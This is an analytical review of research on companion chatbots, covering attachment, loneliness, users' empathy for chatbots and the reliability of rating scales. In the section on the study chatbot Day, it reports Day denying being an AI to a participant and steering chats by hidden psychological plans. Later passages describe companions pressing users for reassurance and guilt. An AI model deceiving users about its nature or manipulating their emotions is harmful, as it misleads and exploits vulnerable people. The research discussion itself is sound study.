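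Phang and colleagues followed the power users' conversations for up to three months. The share with emotional signs stayed level or fell gradually for most users, and rose for a small group. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and a person's most intense day is usually followed by more ordinary ones. The rise is harder to dismiss as an artefact, but the researchers could not tell whether it came from the chatbot or from events in the users' lives, about which they had no information.

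### A month with Day

Counts of emotional signs give little information about what the involvement is like. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* and asked 22 adults (average age 24) to have at least eight five-minute chats with it over several weeks.

Day used two language models. Before each chat, one read everything the person had written to Day and drew up a psychological profile, a set of shared memories and goals for the conversation. The other used these to write Day's messages. The researchers told Day to behave like a human friend. When one woman asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI, although she had signed a consent form that described it as one.

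The researchers also gave Day one of two strategies, depending on the date. It either explored a subject in depth and kept asking questions, or followed the user's lead, changed topic often and said it was bored. Participants did not know about the strategies, and 18 of the 22 experienced both.

Participants chatted with Day for an average of 3.4 hours, though only 40 minutes were required. This average overstates the time they spent chatting because it includes every pause shorter than an hour. Participants seldom started more chats than they had to, averaging 8.8 when the minimum was eight, and only one person had more than ten.

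Thirteen participants became more forthcoming when Day remembered something they had told it. One woman told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, saying it could "take my secrets to the grave". Twelve acted on its suggestions, including a man who took his girlfriend to a bookshop because Day had mentioned one. But half of the participants sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda, and one said its questions left her no time to catch her breath. Eight deliberately held things back for privacy, as might be expected, since the researchers had told everyone to chat as if strangers in a coffee shop could overhear.

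At the final interview, the researchers showed each participant the plans and memories Day had been working from. Day had planned to explore the meaning of the coffee one woman drank every day and disliked, and to get at the roots of another participant's guilt. The memories had labels such as "breakthrough moment".

The reveal changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations, but in different ways. The woman whose coffee had interested Day called it "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. A third participant liked the planning because it had spared him a dull partner, but he would rather not have known about it, since he would now always be looking for hooks. Half of the participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had thought Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper,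 but now realised it was following a strategy that never went deep with anyone.

Even so, 16 of the 22 felt that Day had adapted to them in a way that mattered, and people kept talking about what it "wanted" or "decided". Yun and colleagues call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, in which users treat a program as a social partner while knowing what it is. If this is what is happening, knowing that a chatbot is a program protects people from emotional involvement less than one might hope, especially since Hwang and colleagues link seeing agency in a companion to becoming attached to it.

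The interviews can't show how long these reactions last. Participants had known all along that Day was an AI and learned only about its methods, and they gave their reactions within minutes. Nobody went back to chatting afterwards, and someone who said the plan made no difference might still have found the next evening that it did. The study also had no comparison group that chatted without ever learning of the plan.

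### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed people for much longer and let them use chatbots as they pleased. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Each time, people reported how often in the past four months they had used a chatbot socially, such as for conversation, companionship or advice on a life decision, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

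Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent reported some social use of chatbots, and on average participants used them this way no more often at the end of the year than at the beginning. A stable average can hide changes in individual use, but it gives no sign that people in general were steadily turning to chatbots for companionship.

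In surveys taken four months apart, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated in the survey after that. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore each increase the other.

Because the chatting came before the loneliness, the loneliness can't have caused it, but a third factor could have led first to the chatting and later to the loneliness. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and house moves, and these did not explain the rise in use. But a friendship that cools over a year is not a major event, and it might lead someone to use a chatbot in spring and leave them isolated by autumn.

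The result also depended on the measure. Using chatbots more was followed by feeling more isolated on a single question, but not by feeling significantly less connected on a broader scale of social connection. People who felt less connected on that scale still went on to use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatting would barely change it. That is plausible, but a finding that appears on one question and not on a fuller scale could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The finding that loneliness comes before chatbot use is safer because it held on both measures.

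Dunn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student picked at random, or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most in those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This isn't evidence that the chatbot did harm, but it suggests that the comfort people feel just after a chat may not last.

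### Who still has a companion after six months?

Much of what researchers know about deep emotional involvement with chatbots comes from studies of people who are already deeply involved. Marita Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), brings together results from her studies of Replika users before and after they formed a bond with the chatbot.

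Skjuve and colleagues first interviewed 18 people with established Replika relationships about how these had begun. The interviewees described an orderly progression in which they came to trust Replika, told it more, and grew closer to it. This is much as social penetration theory describes, except that Replika had nothing real to disclose in return.

*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 new Replika users for 12 weeks. Bonds grew where Replika could take part in many kinds of interaction and met a need for company or self-reflection. Technical faults and unpredictable behaviour held other relationships back, and some people ended theirs. Questionnaires from 28 newcomers, many of them the same people, showed four patterns in how much they confided over time. These findings concern Replika as it was several years ago, and a more fluent chatbot might lose fewer people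 to faults.

The 18 interviewees could not have included anyone who had given up on Replika. Interviewing only long-term users can greatly overstate how often people become attached to a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people install a companion app, and 100 of them are the sort who will become attached to it. Six months later, 60 of those 100 still use it, as do 45 of the other 900. A researcher who interviews current users will find that 57 per cent are attached, compared with 10 per cent of everyone who tried the app. Recruiting from an online forum for fans of the app would push the figure higher.

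In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people in intimate relationships with chatbots, 50 in long-distance relationships with humans and 50 who lived near their human partners. After adjusting for age, loneliness and intimacy, they found no significant difference in satisfaction. The chatbot users reported somewhat less intimacy, 5.70 on a seven-point scale compared with about 6.2 in the other two groups.

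The researchers admitted people to the chatbot group only if they confirmed that the relationship was intimate, so a high intimacy score was close to an entry requirement. Someone who had tried ChatGPT as a partner and found it hollow would have failed the screening. The human couples were selected too, since the unhappiest had presumably split up, but that selection was probably weaker because most adults have at some point wanted a human partner and very few have wanted a chatbot. Masterson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these relationships may have affected people's satisfaction.

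In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, many participants were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. Their accounts are good evidence that people can feel this way and of how they live with it. They cannot show how many users will come to feel this way, or whether the student, who started a week ago, is likely to.

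Random assignment avoids the problem of self-selection because the researchers decide who gets the companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, for example, people keen on companionship could not choose to be in the Replika group. But most people in such a trial would never have chosen a companion, and three weeks may be too short to show an effect on the few who would. The trial can therefore find little effect on the average participant even if the app has a large effect on people who keep using it.

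*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.ai. On average they agreed that they would be sorry if its chatbots disappeared, scoring 5.01 out of 7. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which covers the same study, reports that users with few friends who went to the chatbots for emotional support had lower wellbeing. Both findings may partly reflect who chooses to use the chatbots, and a survey of current users can't show whether the chatbots lowered their wellbeing.

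The researchers then asked everyone to donate their chat histories, and 237 did. Compared with those who declined, donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, confided in them more and had lower wellbeing. The researchers corrected for some of these differences statistically, but the donated conversations still come disproportionately from people who had already told the chatbot a great deal.

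## Do users come to feel empathy for the chatbot?

Most long studies would miss the empathy the student showed when she apologised to her chatbot for going away. Researchers usually ask users how well the chatbot understood them, and sometimes how sad they would be to lose it, but neither question measures what users feel on the chatbot's behalf. The few experiments that measure empathy for the agent are nearly all short, and several use robots or animated figures that can't hold a conversation.

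### A chatbot with a dusty workplace

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, gave 244 people a reason to feel sorry for a chatbot. Each person worked with it to label 20 pictures, for example as a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 pictures and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologised in conversation, blamed its mistakes on poor cooling, dust and long working hours, and promised to do better. Participants knew it was an AI. The researchers scripted most of its lines, and GPT-4 wrote only a greeting and the first response to each message.

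The chatbot came in eight versions that differed in three ways. It was either "Jamie", with the outline of a person's head as its profile picture, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness or stated the causes of its errors as plain facts. It either used emojis or did not.

After the conversation, participants answered three questions about cognitive empathy, such as whether they had tried to imagine the chatbot's situation. For affective empathy, they rated how sympathetic, softhearted, warm, compassionate, tender and moved they had felt. To measure helping, the researchers asked how willing people were to help the chatbot when it had trouble, for instance by correcting a wrong label. They also rated the emotional support in all 976 messages that people had written to it, on a scale from 1 to 9. Messages scored 1 to 3 ignored or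 denied the chatbot's feelings, while those scored 7 to 9 openly recognised them and offered comfort or a solution.

| Rating | Emotional or factual wording | Human or robot name and picture | Emojis or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy (1 to 7) | 4.77 or 3.26 | 4.34 or 3.71 | no significant difference |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.58 or 2.96 | 3.39 or 3.15 | no significant difference |
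| Willingness to help (1 to 5) | 4.11 or 3.76 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Comfort in messages (1 to 9) | 3.0 or 2.2 | 2.9 or 2.4 | 3.0 or 2.2 |

The comfort scores in the table are typical values, converted back from the logarithms that the researchers analysed.

Emotional wording had the largest effect on both kinds of empathy. Emojis led people to comfort the chatbot more, but did not make them feel more empathy. Li and colleagues suggest that emojis may trigger a social habit, much as Nass would have predicted. If so, comforting a chatbot is an unreliable sign of concern for it.

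People also offered the chatbot very little comfort. Even with emotional wording, the typical score was at the top of the range for messages that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings. The typical score was about 4.4 when the chatbot had all three humanlike features and 1.7 when it had none.

However, people may feel more empathy than they express in writing. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 Americans tried to support a language model playing a person in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and 22 per cent of their messages did things that make people feel less heard, such as giving unrequested advice. Their empathy was for an imagined human, so the experiment doesn't show what people feel for a chatbot, but it suggests that a low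 comfort score could hide some sympathy.

Li and colleagues used a mediation analysis to explain why some versions of the chatbot got more help. Emotional wording seemed to increase help through both kinds of empathy, and the human name and picture through affective empathy only. This explanation is weaker because participants rated their empathy only after they had comforted the chatbot or declined to. Someone who has just typed "don't worry" may report feeling compassionate partly because they typed it.

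When the researchers asked people why they had comforted the chatbot, 38 of those who met an emotional version cited its display of emotion. One person who met a version with emojis wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." Those who refused to comfort it mostly said it was only a program.

Participants didn't rate their empathy before the conversation, and the whole session took about 20 minutes, so the experiment shows which chatbots people felt more empathy for but not whether that empathy grows.

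### The same agent, rated twice

Takahiro Tsumura and Seiji Yamada have asked people about the same agent before and after a task. In *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025), they tested whether people feel more empathy for an agent they can recognise as an individual. In Japan, 392 participants watched four animated agents clear a string of random letters, then had 50 seconds to type 150 letters themselves, too little time to finish. Half saw agents in four different colours, and half saw four green agents. Afterwards, half of the participants got a message that the green agent on the left had finished the letters they had missed.

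Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *IKEA effect and empathy for robots*, asked the same 12 questions about a LEGO robot dog. The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value things more when they have built them themselves. Forty people, in pairs, spent about 45 minutes building either one dog together or one each, then watched it run for about five minutes. They rated their empathy for the dog and for the other person. Scores on the 12 questions range from 12 to 60.

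| Whom the empathy was for | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated agent that had helped | 196 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Animated agent that had not helped | 196 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| LEGO dog | 40 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| The other person in the room | 40 | 43.4 | 43.3 |

Colour made no difference to empathy, but it is a weak test of individuality. A chatbot that remembers the student's father is more of an individual to her than a green cartoon among three others.

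Receiving help from the agent had a slight effect on empathy. According to the paper's abstract, help increased empathy, but empathy only held steady after help and fell by less than a point without it, and the two groups did not differ significantly at the end. Trust rose by 8 to 10 points on a 77-point scale whether or not the agent had helped. People can evidently come to trust an agent's abilities within minutes without feeling more empathy for it. Those who had received help were more willing to do some of the agents' typing in return (45 out of 100, against 37 for those who had not), though nobody had to do it.

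Empathy for the LEGO dog rose by about 3.5 points, mostly because people reported taking its perspective more. Affective empathy did not change significantly. Building the dog alone or together made no difference, and people still felt more empathy for the other person than for the dog.

Tsumura and Yamada attribute the rise in empathy scores to building the robot dog, but no group spent the hour with a ready-made one. Participants had seen only a video of the dog when they first answered the questions, and a real one was moving in front of them when they answered again. That difference alone could have raised their scores. The questions also don't fit a robot dog well, since one is about whether the character's story moves you.

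Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all*, looked for concern in people's behaviour. They lent 32 people Cozmo, a small toy-like robot that can show emotions and play games, to keep at home for three days. On the first and last days, participants chose one of three objects, for example two blue pens and a black one, knowing that Cozmo would choose from the other two. Taking a blue pen leaves Cozmo a choice of colours, so the researchers counted it as considerate.

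Over the three days, Cozmo's score on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale rose, but people were no more considerate towards it. Their choices were much the same as when nobody chose after them. If anything, those who found Cozmo more humanlike were less considerate on the third day, though this link fell just short of statistical significance.

Perhaps people saw no reason to save a pen for a robot. When Nientimp and colleagues asked others to rate the objects' usefulness out of 10, the average was 5.76 for humans and 1.30 for robots. They then repeated the task online with 200 students, using objects that seemed equally useful to both, such as routers and USB sticks. This time people made considerate choices for a robot about as often as for a human. But these students had only read about the robot, so it is unknown whether spending three days with Cozmo would have made people more likely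 to save useful objects for it.

### Does repeated contact with robots tell us about chatbots?

Tsumura and Yamada's typing study cites a systematic review for the finding that empathy for robots can grow through repeated interactions. That review, Morgante, Susinna and colleagues' *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* (2024), covers 11 studies of adults and robots but describes no such growth in them. It does report that empathy "tended to grow more" when robots had humanlike traits, but this compares different robots, not earlier and later meetings. The closest it comes to describing growth over repeated interactions is a study in which empathy developed while people and a robot solved a maze together.

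Morgante and colleagues rate the overall quality of the evidence as low, and the studies measured empathy too differently to combine their results. Some measured perceived empathy, or how empathic the robot seemed.

Much of what raised empathy in these studies requires a body. For example, people reacted more strongly to robots with more detailed facial expressions, but a text chatbot has no face and can't be physically harmed. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, another review limited to robots with bodies, opens with the public shock when HitchBOT, a cute robot, was destroyed. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a shutdown, but users who said goodbye in Kirk and colleagues' trial may have done so out of politeness or their own sense of loss rather than concern for the chatbot.

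One finding in the review probably carries over to chatbots. People felt different amounts of empathy for a robot that failed at a task, depending on whether it told a sad, funny or neutral story about the failure. A chatbot can also tell a sad story, and the emotional version of Li and colleagues' chatbot did much the same in text.

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants talked with either the humanoid robot Pepper or a voice chatbot. Both used GPT-4o and spoke in an empathetic or a neutral tone. The conversation was about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, and the researchers measured how many hours people would volunteer to help her. Neither the body nor the tone made a significant difference. Because the study measured empathy for Katie, it doesn't show whether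 having a body changes how people feel about the machine.

### Guilt without belief

Interviews give better evidence that people can feel for a text chatbot over a longer period. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described feeling responsible for their companion's emotional wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another user complained about being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs.

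*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to be "hurting the chatbot", though the user knew the chatbot was not real. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about half of the Replika users attributed genuine humanlike qualities to the chatbot, but some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought it had those qualities.

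The teenager's guilt is not quite the same as empathy, because it may have come from breaking a promise, as when people abandon a diet, and not from imagining how the chatbot felt. These accounts also come from people who were already deeply involved, so they can't show how common such feelings are. They do show that users can behave as though a chatbot might have feelings without believing that it does.

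### Why might empathy fail to develop?

The simplest explanation is that people don't think the chatbot has feelings to empathize with. In all four weeks, Hwang and colleagues' participants rated Study Bot lower than their own companions on experience, the capacity to feel. The ChatGPT users in *Digital Companionship* thought the chatbot might understand emotions but not have them. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost everyone interviewed saw chatbots' empathy as an imitation, and most thought it differed from human empathy mainly because a chatbot can't share a feeling or care.

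Researchers have tested this explanation only indirectly. Li and colleagues' emotional wording increased people's empathy and raised their ratings of how much of a mind the chatbot had from 2.70 to 4.14 on a seven-point scale. That fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the change in ratings caused the change in empathy. By contrast, in Nientimp and colleagues' online experiment, describing the robot as having emotions and intentions made people no more considerate towards it. Considerate choices rose by about 7 per cent with or without that description. The guilty teenager is also hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy requires belief.

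Another possible explanation is that the conversation centres on the student. She talks about her troubles, and a well-behaved chatbot asks more about them without mentioning any of its own, so she has little to sympathise with even if she is willing. Li and colleagues' study can't test this, because all eight versions of their chatbot talked about their own difficulties. In their typing study, Tsumura and Yamada cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people felt more empathy for an agent that disclosed things about itself, especially when the disclosure suited the situation. That supports this explanation, at least for brief encounters. Testing it over weeks would mean giving some users a chatbot with troubles of its own and others one that only listens, and asking both groups every week how they feel towards it.

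A chatbot may tell users that it has no feelings. Developers generally train language models not to claim feelings, so the models refuse to say they are conscious, according to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026). The researchers trained five small models to express feelings and intentions, and trained copies to do the opposite. They compared the two versions on reasoning, truthfulness and bias, but did not measure how people responded to them.

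The effect of such denials on users' empathy therefore remains untested. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that expressed emotion with one that stated facts, but neither denied having feelings. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that companions reassure users with lines such as "I don't experience distress when offline", so that people feel less guilty about leaving. This might work for the student, who apologised because her chatbot had hinted that it would miss her, but it might do less for the teenager, who already knew that the chatbot was not real.

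## How far can the ratings be trusted?

Most of the findings so far depend on ratings from questionnaires, often Godspeed or an adaptation of it. When researchers tested Godspeed, some of its five scales worked much better than others.

### Do the five scales measure five things?

The questions on a scale should agree with one another, which researchers check with Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* questions, and the average correlation between any two of them is *r*, then in its simplest form

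alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, and the usual minimum is 0.7. After the chat week in Ho and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.89 for the five likeability questions, which implies an average correlation between questions of about 0.62. It was only 0.53 for the three perceived safety questions, which implies an average correlation of about 0.27.

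The table compares these figures with two smaller studies. For *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu had 32 people rate a text chatbot, a voice assistant and a robot, all running on the same language model. Tarlan and Erdal had ten students rate a robot and an avatar. They also quote the range of alphas that Steven Stroessner reported in a 2020 review.

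| Scale | Stroessner's range | Ho and colleagues, after chatting | Kim and colleagues | Tarlan and Erdal, robot and avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 and 0.70 |
| Animacy | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.30 and 0.38 |
| Likeability | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 and 0.80 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.73 |
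| Perceived safety | not given | 0.53 | 0.72, after a correction | left out |

The two very low animacy figures come from only ten people, so they may be due to chance. The safety scale has a more persistent problem. Kim and colleagues first got an alpha of −0.27, because their form put "surprised" at the high end along with "relaxed" and "calm". Reversing that question raised alpha to 0.72, but they dropped the scale anyway because they thought its questions had little to do with safety. According to Tarlan and Erdal, Bartneck's (2023) review of the evidence on the form, *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, found consistent reliability for every scale except this one.

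Alpha can't show whether two scales measure different things. Researchers check that with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) describes an analysis of answers from 215 people. The likeability and perceived intelligence questions mostly formed separate groups, as they should. Several anthropomorphism questions fitted better with animacy, and some animacy questions with anthropomorphism. One of the three safety questions also went with animacy. Answers from 195 people to a Polish version of the questionnaire formed four groups, with none for animacy.

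If perceived intelligence rises and likeability does not, researchers can take the difference fairly seriously. They need much stronger evidence for a gap between humanlikeness and animacy, such as the one Ho and colleagues reported, because the questionnaire barely separates the two.

Other scales could replace Godspeed. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* describes the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which has six questions each on warmth, competence and discomfort. The discomfort questions could be useful for chatbots, since a user may find a very affectionate one both kind and unsettling, and the Godspeed likeability scale would mainly record the kindness. But the Robotic Social Attributes Scale has no separate score for humanlikeness, and its Portuguese version kept only 10 of the 18 questions. The newer Social Perception of Robots Scale does score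 humanlikeness, and its developers tested it on 1,032 people, mostly from German-speaking countries.

Both questionnaires were designed for robots. Long studies use the same scale repeatedly, so it needs to be *responsive*, meaning that its score changes when the person's opinion does. Researchers also need to know how much the score varies when the person's opinion hasn't changed. By mid-2023, validation studies had covered 27 questionnaires on how people see social and domestic robots, including these two, but none of those studies had tested either property.

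### Rating the same chatbot again

Before their first conversation, participants can only rate chatbots in general, so it is hard to take a true baseline. Ho and colleagues took none, and *Tailored to you* first measured competence after the first session. That trial asked one question both before and after the week, about how comfortable people would be asking a chatbot for advice. But the first time it gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and the second time it was about the chatbot they had been using. A change in the answers could come from the week or from the change in the question.

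A no-chat control group has the same difficulty, because its members have no conversation to judge. It works better for outcomes about the participants themselves, such as loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the 296 students in Dunn and colleagues' experiment were in their first semester. Loneliness may well change during a first term whatever students do, and the group that kept a journal shows how much change to expect without a chat.

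*Tailored to you* had no such comparison group. By the end of the week, its participants found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from AI, and to tell it intimate things. The change may have come from five days of conversation, but it may also have come from being asked whether these things were acceptable while being paid to do them.

People who can guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Ventura and Köbis (2024), in *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, raise this problem for one-off experiments, which often draw attention to the AI. Repeating the same form every evening gives people more chances to guess. Ho and colleagues hid their purpose until they had finished collecting data, so that early participants could not tell later ones. Guessing is a poor explanation for differences between versions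 of a chatbot, since each participant usually meets only one version without knowing about the others. It is a better explanation for a slow rise in ratings in every group.

Dropout also affects trends over time more than comparisons between groups, as long as people leave every group at similar rates. It may explain part of the recovery in perceived intelligence that Hwang and colleagues reported. Kirk and colleagues checked for its effects by giving more weight to people who resembled those who had left. If only four in five people of a certain kind stayed, each one who stayed counts as 1.25 people. Their results held. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured, and someone who left because they were bored may match someone who stayed on all of those characteristics.

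Ratings near the top of a scale are biased towards decline because they have little room to rise. Tarlan and Erdal's robot averaged 4.9 out of 5 for being friendly, kind and nice. Suppose ten people all rate a chatbot 5 at first, and later five like it more and five like it less. Those who like it more can only give it 5 again, so if the others give it 4, the average falls to 4.5.

People's standards can also change between ratings, which psychologists call a response shift. This may have happened in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A response shift can hide an improvement in someone's opinion. The student might rate the chatbot's intelligence 4 on Monday, when she compares it with her bank's chatbot, and 4 again on Sunday, when she compares it with her lecturer, even though she now thinks more highly of it. A response shift can also make it look as if an unchanged opinion has fallen, and it may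 account for part of the second-week drop that Hwang and colleagues found. Researchers could test for it by having people rate the same recorded conversation every week. Falling ratings would suggest that people's standards had risen, although boredom with the recording could have the same effect.

Finally, a chatbot with memory adapts to the user while the user adapts to it, so either adaptation could change the ratings. Ventura and Köbis suggest that researchers build their own chatbots and let them adapt only at set times, chosen at random for each group. If ratings jump after each chatbot adjustment, whenever it happens, the adjustments are probably the cause.

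### "This chatbot" and "AI"

Using one chatbot for a week may change someone's opinion of it but barely change their opinion of AI in general, which is also shaped by news stories, films and arguments with colleagues. In Ho and colleagues' study, overall attitudes to AI were almost the same after chatting (3.37 out of 5) as after journalling (3.40), although perceived empathy was much higher after chatting. Studies that ask only about AI in general could therefore miss changes in how people see their own chatbot.

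Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendlier model left people slightly more inclined to believe that AI in general really is conscious. After a single session, the difference was only 0.9 points out of 100 and not significant. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to all of them. But the month-long group answered just after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after theirs. When asked about "AI assistants", the month-long group may have been thinking mainly of the one they had just talked to.

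### One rise, three effect sizes

*Tailored to you* found that perceived competence rose over five days, while Ho and colleagues found no difference in perceived intelligence after five evenings. We need to put these results on the same scale to tell whether they conflict.

Competence ratings rose by 0.56 points over the week, or 0.14 for each of the four intervals between sessions, on a scale with a 10-point range. An individual rating can't change by 0.14, so this is an average over people whose ratings changed by at least one whole step and people whose ratings didn't change.

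The same arithmetic works for Kirk and colleagues' trial. Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the friendlier models and rose by 0.19 for the reserved ones, narrowing the gap by 0.36 points a session. Over the 19 steps between 20 sessions, that makes 6.8 points out of 100, which matches the reported narrowing of about 7. As a share of the scale, competence ratings changed more in five days (5.6 per cent) than engagingness ratings did in four weeks for either kind of model (3.2 and 3.6 per cent).

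A change is harder to detect when people vary more, so researchers divide it by a standard deviation to get an effect size, *d*. When each person gives two ratings, the relevant figure is the standard deviation of individual people's changes. A study of *n* people then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8/√*n*, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance. With 52 people, the detectable effect is about 0.39.

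*Tailored to you* reports that competence ratings rose by *d* = 0.15 a session, or 0.60 over four steps. Ho and colleagues' 52 students should have been enough to detect an effect that size easily. But the Google DeepMind researchers calculated *d* by dividing by the *residual* standard deviation, the scatter left after the statistical model has fitted a separate line to each person's ratings. This excludes the lasting differences between generous and harsh raters, which were large. The resulting *d* is therefore bigger than the more usual method would give, which divides by the standard deviation of all the ratings.

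Their published variances allow a rough calculation of all three.

| What the 0.56-point rise is divided by | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Residual scatter, as in *Tailored to you* | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| All ratings, the more usual method | 1.87 | 0.30 |
| Individual changes from first to fifth session, as in Ho and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.33 |

The second figure, 1.87, is the square root of the sum of the variance between people (2.62) and the residual variance (0.87). The third combines the variance in people's slopes over four steps (16 × 0.07) with the residual variance of two ratings (2 × 0.87).

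The rise was about 0.33 on Ho and colleagues' own measure. A study of 52 people would miss an effect of that size more than a third of the time, so their null result does little to contradict it.

Their margin of error, a stricter test, allows a difference in perceived intelligence from −0.20 to 0.21 on a five-point scale. The rise in competence, converted to that scale, is 0.22, just outside the range. But the rise has its own margin of error, roughly 0.16 to 0.29, so the two ranges overlap. Both results could be right if the true rise was small.

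Ho and colleagues' Bayes factor, which favoured no difference, doesn't settle the matter either. They used their software's default settings, which put half the weight on effects larger than about 0.7 in either direction. The calculation therefore mostly compares no effect with large effects, and provides little evidence about an effect of 0.2.

### What people do

Measuring behaviour avoids several of these problems, because message counts aren't capped at 5 and don't depend on people's shifting ideas of what counts as intelligent. Ventura and Köbis recommend tracking how often and how long people talk to a chatbot, and what they talk about, since people may not notice that they are coming to rely on it. In many of the trials described so far, though, the researchers decided how often people talked, so the frequency mostly reflects who followed instructions.

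Counts of what people say can also mislead, because they don't measure how personal each statement is. *Tailored to you* counted personal statements by using a language model to split each message into single claims and sort them into feelings, opinions, experiences and facts. On a test of 65 short texts, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But its instructions gave "I prefer red wine over white" as an example of an opinion, and that counts as much as an opinion about one's marriage. The memory group's extra statements were mostly opinions and personal experiences, so people in that group may have been right not to rate their conversations as more intimate.

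An action that takes time or effort, such as staying unpaid to say goodbye in Kirk and colleagues' trial, is harder to dismiss than a rating. But it doesn't show why people did it, and because it happens only once, it can't show a trend.

Even behaviour that researchers track every day can have two opposite explanations. In Quan and colleagues' study of PAIR, opening messages got about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or more than a third shorter over the 14 days. People may have been losing interest, or they may have learned how little they needed to type. The rising helpfulness ratings make loss of interest the less likely explanation, but researchers could not have known that from message lengths alone.
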